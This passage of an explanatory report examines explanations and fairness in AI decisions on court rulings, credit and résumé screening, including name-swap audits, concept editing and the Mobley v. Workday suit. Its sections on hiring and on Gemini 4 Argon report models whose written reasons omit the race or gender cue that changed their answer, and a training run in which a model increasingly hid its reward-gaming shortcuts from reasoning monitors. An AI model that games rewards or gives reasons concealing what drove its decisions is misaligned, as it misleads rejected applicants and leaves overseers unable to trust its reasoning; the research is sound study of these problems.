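An explanation may also discourage people from challenging a decision. In November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* announced a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third group got no explanation. They answered on seven-point scales:

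| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The release offers the paper by email but omits its title and journal, the size of each group, and the uncertainty of the averages. It presents the results as good news for courts. Whether they are also good news for litigants depends on whether the rulings were right, and the release has no information on that. An explanation that prevents a hopeless appeal saves everyone time and money, but an explanation of a wrong ruling may persuade someone to give up a case she would have won.

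Respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Explanations apparently increased participants' trust in the process largely by making the court seem to take them seriously. This is also a reason for caution, because an inaccurate explanation could have the same effect. A better experiment would include both correct and mistaken rulings, because a useful explanation should make people less likely to appeal against the correct ones and more likely to appeal against the mistaken ones.

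Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia reported a finding similar to the one about trust in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. People regarded AI judges as less fair than human ones, but a hearing or a more interpretable decision narrowed the gap. This study also measured how fair a procedure seems. Neither study measured whether people who receive an explanation detect more errors and get more of them corrected, which is what the loan applicant needs to know.

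### Letting affected people define fairness

Applicants could also influence the standards others use to judge the model. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people with no training in AI how they would test a credit model for fairness. The model was a logistic regression trained on the German credit data. Each participant described fairness in everyday language, learned about eight standard measures, and then turned their ideas into testable criteria with help from a computer tool and a researcher. Sessions averaged about 95 minutes.

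The participants wrote 47 criteria. Only 15 used a single standard measure, and 13 of those concerned features outside the usual protected ones. One participant, for example, wanted unskilled workers with good credit to have the same chance of approval as other people with good credit. Another wanted to protect both people under 25 and people over 65 from age discrimination. Experts working with these data typically consider only the younger group.

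The largest group, 18 criteria, concerned how the model works rather than whom it approves. Ten of these would ban features such as gender, foreign worker status or having a telephone. Such bans are understandable, but they wouldn't guarantee fair results, as Amsterdam found after leaving nationality out of its welfare model.

Three participants independently came up with the measure that matters most to a wrongly refused applicant, the share of creditworthy people the model rejects. It was not among the eight measures the researchers had introduced. A bank that consulted only its risk department might have focused on defaults, which cost it money directly.

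The study shows that people without technical training can write precise criteria if they get enough help. It doesn't show that their criteria would change a real system, since no bank was involved. The model also made no decisions about the participants, and 12 of them had already had a loan approved. At least one participant said that being an immigrant had led to an earlier rejection, and wanted the model to protect others from the same treatment.

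Survey results on fairness can depend on who takes part. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 85 people about an imaginary cancer test, recruiting them through a computer science department, graduate dormitories and online data science groups. When participants saw that models trained separately on two racial groups differed in accuracy, they tended to rate a combined model as fairer if it preserved the difference. They were less accepting of the difference when they attributed it to unbalanced data. Patients in the group with less accurate diagnoses might judge this differently, but the survey was not designed to test that.

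### People with little money, time or legal help

All of these routes require the applicant to notice a possible error, find documents, choose queries or argue with a loan officer, perhaps in a second language. People with the least time and money may also be the most likely to need to challenge a decision. In Rotterdam, weak Dutch raised a welfare recipient's risk score and would also have made a letter of explanation harder to read.

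Stewart provides the only figures here that compare people by their resources. In nine (28%) of the 32 resolved cases where plaintiffs had private lawyers or none, they had no access to evidence about the system. Government agencies had access to such evidence in all 34 cases they brought. Plaintiffs in the first group won 17 of the 23 cases with evidence and one of the nine without. The categories describe legal representation, not income, so someone who can afford a private lawyer counts as having few resources. Everyone in the sample had also managed to start a formal challenge, so the figures exclude people who gave up before that.

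Stewart proposes several kinds of help, including reports at the reading level of a 13- or 14-year-old, publicly funded testers, and trained staff in libraries. The testing system would be available in every language spoken by more than 5% of the people affected, which could still exclude many applicants in a city with many small language communities. Stewart concedes that most people may need a professional to run the tests, as trained testers do in American housing discrimination cases. None of these proposals has been tried with refused applicants.

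The studies of how people respond don't fill the gap. The Dublin release describes its participants only as UK adults. Luo and colleagues recruited through a university's public postings and social media, and acknowledge that future work needs larger samples and people from marginalised groups. Someone with two jobs would struggle to attend a 95-minute session, and taking part with a researcher present is different from opening a refusal letter alone.

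Institutions rarely collect the missing information. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports on a review of AI in the justice system, which found that the system measures efficiency gains but not whether AI helps people deal with their legal problems. A bank could start by recording which refused applicants ask for an explanation, which challenge the decision and which succeed, broken down by income, first language and access to advice. It would also have to contact a sample of those who never replied, because its records of challenges would not include someone who would have repaid but didn't understand the refusal letter.

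## Language models that screen job applicants

Unlike an SVM, a language model can both reject a job applicant and write the rejection letter. The reasons it gives may be fluent, relevant to the job and true of the applicant, but still leave out what caused the rejection.

### From a résumé to a yes or no

A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. To screen applicants, an employer writes a prompt, which might contain instructions, a job description and a résumé, and asks for a yes or a no. The program splits this text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its activation. Dozens of layers then revise the activations, adding information from earlier tokens, so what the model computes at the word "engineer" can depend on the name at the top of the résumé.

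From the last activation the model computes a number z for every token that could come next. The odds of a yes against a no are

P(yes) / P(no) = exp(z_yes − z_no)

If the employer sets the model to write the more likely of "yes" and "no", the applicant gets an interview when z_yes is greater than z_no. The difference is a score with a threshold of zero, as in an SVM. But nobody has listed the features, and any word can raise or lower the score by an amount that depends on the rest of the text and on billions of weights. An employer who adds a paragraph about the company's culture to the prompt changes the scoring rule for every applicant and can't see how.

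The model writes its reasons in the same way, one token at a time. When the answer comes first, the reasons can't have influenced it. Employers can ask for the reasons first, a format called chain of thought, so that the answer depends on them as well as on the résumé. The applicant's name could still affect the answer, either directly or by changing which reasons the model writes. If it changes the reasons, they do lead to the answer, but they don't show why the model wrote them rather than others.

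### Testing a written reason

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines written reasoning as faithful to the extent that its steps match the process that produced the answer. The same requirement for a post-hoc explanation is called fidelity. Nobody can read the process directly from the weights, so researchers usually look for behaviour that contradicts the stated reasons.

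To check a model's stated reasons for a decision, a researcher can submit the same résumé twice under different names. If the model reliably gives the same answer to the same prompt, but its answer changes with the name, then the name made the difference. If neither explanation mentions the name, the explanations omitted a deciding factor. The test can only catch details that someone thought to vary, and an unchanged answer provides no information about the stated reasons.

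Other tests alter the model's reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after all these changes, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning, and *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that answers often did stay the same. It also relays an objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside. The objection is sound, but it matters less to a rejected applicant, who has a complaint if the answer changes with her name, whatever the mechanism.

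Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* measured how often models disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers put hints into multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. *Lie to Me* reports that another experiment found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that it tested only one type of hint on one exam.

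### Real résumés under changed names

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) applied the name test to hiring. The researchers used 111 real résumés from IT workers and signalled race and gender through names and pronouns. They tested models including three commercial ones (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four whose weights anyone can download (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3). Newer models have since replaced most of them.

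Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, and the main results average over the four. One instruction explicitly forbade both favouring and disfavouring historically disadvantaged groups. With a plain prompt, these instructions kept the gaps in interview rates to about two percentage points or less.

The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by naming the employer (Meta or General Motors in most tests), giving the job's location and adding a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. Mistral's gap grew from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. The three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points with Meta's details when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they had to write reasons first, but returned when the prompt added that the company wanted only the top 10% of candidates. The gap reached 15 points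 under some individual instructions.

Wherever gaps emerged, they favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller. Removing the sentences in Meta's text about people from varied backgrounds, an obvious possible cause, left gaps of similar size.

Karvonen and Marks conclude that realistic details bring out bias that instructions can't control. Some of the increase may simply be because more candidates were near the acceptance threshold. With the plain prompt, the four downloadable models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates, so few can have been close to the threshold. With the realistic prompt, Mistral accepted 40%. If a name shifts every score by the same small amount, it reverses more decisions when more candidates are near the threshold, so the bias may already have been in the scores with the plain prompt but changed few decisions.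 An auditor could check this by comparing z_yes − z_no for the two names as well as the final answers.

Removing names from the résumés wouldn't solve the problem. In another test, the researchers removed them and added a line about membership in a college's alumni network. Candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, got more interviews than those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The researchers acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or region.

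### Reasons that never mentioned race or gender

Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasons for references to race or gender wherever the commercial models showed a significant gap. They used keywords and then had GPT-4o review the texts, but found no references.

In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the name and pronoun on 63 résumés, and it never acknowledged this in its reasoning. If it acknowledged the influence in 5% of such cases, the chance of finding no acknowledgement in a sample of 63 would be about 1 in 25.

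The explanation an applicant would read can change with the name on the résumé. One résumé describes someone with about 20 years in military IT and a degree in electrical engineering. Under the name Tamika Williams, the candidate gets an interview. The stated reason is that the experience, degree and leadership outweigh the government background and a résumé format that could be more polished. The candidate is rejected under the name Todd Baker, and the reasons given are an outdated format, the government background and a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

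If the employer sent Todd these reasons, he could check each one against his résumé and find it accurate. He might spend a year at a technology company to fill the gap, although Tamika had the same gap and still got an interview. The sender of a wrongly filtered email at least gets a list of words that did affect the score. Todd's letter is much easier to understand but gives him less to contest, because he would need to compare his file with Tamika's, which he can't see.

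The researchers suggest that reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, which a model can't solve without working through the steps. A model can screen a résumé without such steps, and almost any résumé contains plausible reasons to accept or reject the applicant. The researchers also looked inside some models and found features related to race and gender more easily in later layers than by working back from the final output. The models may therefore process information that their reasoning omits, but the researchers examined few models and warn that the pattern may be due to chance.

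### Editing what the model represents

Instructions ask a model to ignore race. Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the information from its activations, with a technique called affine concept editing. They prepared it on short artificial scenarios about hiring, credit and similar decisions, written in versions that differ in the person's race or gender. For each layer and each of the two attributes, the procedure is as follows:

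1. Run both versions through the model and average the activations, which gives one average for each group, r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u along which the groups differ.
3. Find the neutral point halfway between the groups, b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. When the model reads a real résumé, replace every activation v with v − (v·u − b)u.

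The last step moves each activation to the neutral point along u and leaves it unchanged in every direction at right angles to u. For example, if activations had two numbers instead of thousands, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 3, the same résumé under two names might give (5, 2.5) and (2.6, −0.7), which lie at 5 and 1 along u. The edit turns both into (3.8, 0.9), so later layers receive the same activation for both names.

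Real activations rarely differ along a single line, and the method removes only the part of the difference that lies along one. The researchers subtract the race and gender corrections together, which brings an activation exactly to both neutral points only if the two directions are at right angles.

Even so, the edit reduced the gaps in the realistic prompts to below 2.5 points in every case and typically to below 1. It also reduced the gaps linked to colleges, although the scenarios used to find the directions did not involve colleges. Earlier researchers who edited race representations in two smaller models had removed only about half the bias, and their edits transferred poorly to new prompts.

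The cost varied by model. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and the share of candidates accepted with the realistic prompt:

| Model | Exam, before | Exam, after | Accepted, before | Accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
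| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, which can't fully explain the increase for Gemma-3 12B. No racial gap in this comparison was larger than 11 points, so before the edit neither racial group's rate can have been above about 59%. Afterwards the average was 67%, so the edit raised acceptance rates for everyone. Mistral accepted fewer candidates after the edit. If its 11-point gap comes from the same runs, Black candidates' rate fell from about 45% to 33%, while White candidates' rate hardly changed. An employer would want to know about such effects before using the edit, and might have to adjust the threshold.

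An employer needs access to the model's activations to use the method, and providers of commercial models generally don't offer it. The experiments covered two races and two genders, but not age or disability. The prompts contained no detailed job descriptions, and there was no data on who would have done the job well, so the experiments couldn't measure how often each group was wrongly rejected. The edit makes decisions fairer in one respect, but it doesn't explain them to applicants.

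### Audits with opposite results

Bias in favour of Black candidates is the reverse of what field experiments with human recruiters have found. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested whether the direction depends on the model. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs, identical within each pair except for a distinctively Black or White name. They used a further set of pairs to compare men and women. The models answered with a single word, always the likeliest one, so the study has no written reasons to examine. Some of the results, in percentage points:

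| Model | Racial gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12, favours White names | 1.92, favours men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | 5.80, favours women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04, favours Black names | 2.12, favours women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67, favours Black names | 0.18, favours women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | not significant | not significant |

The oldest model had a larger gap than the 1.6 points a field experiment found among large American employers. None of the later models significantly favoured White or male names. Gao and colleagues think developers' efforts to align models with human values first overcorrected the old bias and then came closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and they had only one model from before 2024.

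Average gaps also understate how often a name changes a model's answer. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, favoured Black names by 3.01 points, the largest racial gap in the study. But it gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. These figures imply that it favoured the Black candidate in about 2,180 of those pairs and the White candidate in about 1,460. Two White names might also have received different answers quite often, but the researchers didn't compare any such pairs. An applicant rejected because of her name has been treated arbitrarily, even if the opposite result in another pair offsets hers in the average.

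Reviews of earlier work also show that studies disagree. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a 2024 audit in which language models used to retrieve résumés reproduced many of the race and gender disparities of older hiring software. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, describes a widespread preference for women, but also an experiment in which ChatGPT picked up the gendered language of job advertisements in male-dominated fields. The direction of bias may therefore depend on how an employer words its advertisement. A result for one model and prompt is weak evidence about another, so an employer has to repeat the name test on its own system and again whenever the provider updates the model.

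### Penalties for saying the wrong thing

A developer who found race in a model's written reasons might be tempted to train the model not to mention it, but the model could then keep using race without saying so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google unintentionally penalized the model's written reasoning for shortcuts, which were ways of earning a good grade without properly doing the task. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

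*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, of which 11 went unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, of which 46 went unmentioned. Anyone monitoring the model by reading its reasoning would have seen an improvement. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline.

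This was one small run, not part of any released model, and it didn't involve résumés. But the same thing could happen in hiring, because a penalty on the word "race" rewards a model for leaving the word out, whether or not race still affects its decisions. The models in the experiment by Karvonen and Marks never mentioned race or gender, so a penalty would have had nothing to suppress. It isn't known whether earlier training had taught them not to mention either.

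Anthropic's rates of 25% and 39% don't transfer directly to hiring either. Developers train models not to discriminate, so a model may mention a hint in an exam question more readily than an applicant's race. The 63 résumés are closer to a real case, but they cover only one model, one employer's text and one type of job. They are enough to show that a model's failure to mention race in its reasons is not evidence that race had no effect.

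### Mobley v. Workday

In these experiments, researchers could run the model as often as they liked, but Derek Mobley has been trying since 2023 to find out whether software kept him out of work. He alleges that an algorithm from Workday, which sells personnel software, discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

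In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin, of a federal court in California, provisionally allowed other applicants to join Mobley in a collective claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports a further ruling that claims under California law can proceed because Workday has its headquarters there. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported in September that the applicants now also want to sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. The court hasn't decided whether to allow the class action or whether anyone suffered discrimination.

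Workday replied on 10 November 2026 with two filings that oppose the class and ask the judge to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

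The filings name three disputed features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them, using different training data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. These descriptions don't establish whether any of them uses a language model, so the audits of GPT-4o and Gemma are not evidence about Workday's software.

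The applicants have learned much less about what happened to them individually. To stay in the age collective, each must show that the software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" her, and Workday argues that no evidence of this exists for the great majority. An applicant sees only a rejection or silence, so she would need records from Workday or the employer to prove it. Rotterdam's welfare recipients had the same difficulty, since they didn't know a score existed. The American rules that entitle refused borrowers to reasons don't apply to jobs.

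Workday also points out that applicants report the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features as from nearly 500 that hadn't. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. People join such a lawsuit because employers rejected them, so their statements will describe rejections whatever the software did. A fair test would compare rejection rates for similar applicants with and without the features.

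Workday says that the data the applicants obtained from it contain no ages, and that their expert neither analysed age nor gave an opinion on what caused the rejections. Without ages, nobody can compare how the software scored older and younger people. The applicants could instead run a matched-pair test like the ones in the audits, submitting résumés that differ only in signs of age, such as graduation year. They would need access to the versions of the software in use when the employers rejected them, with each employer's configuration.
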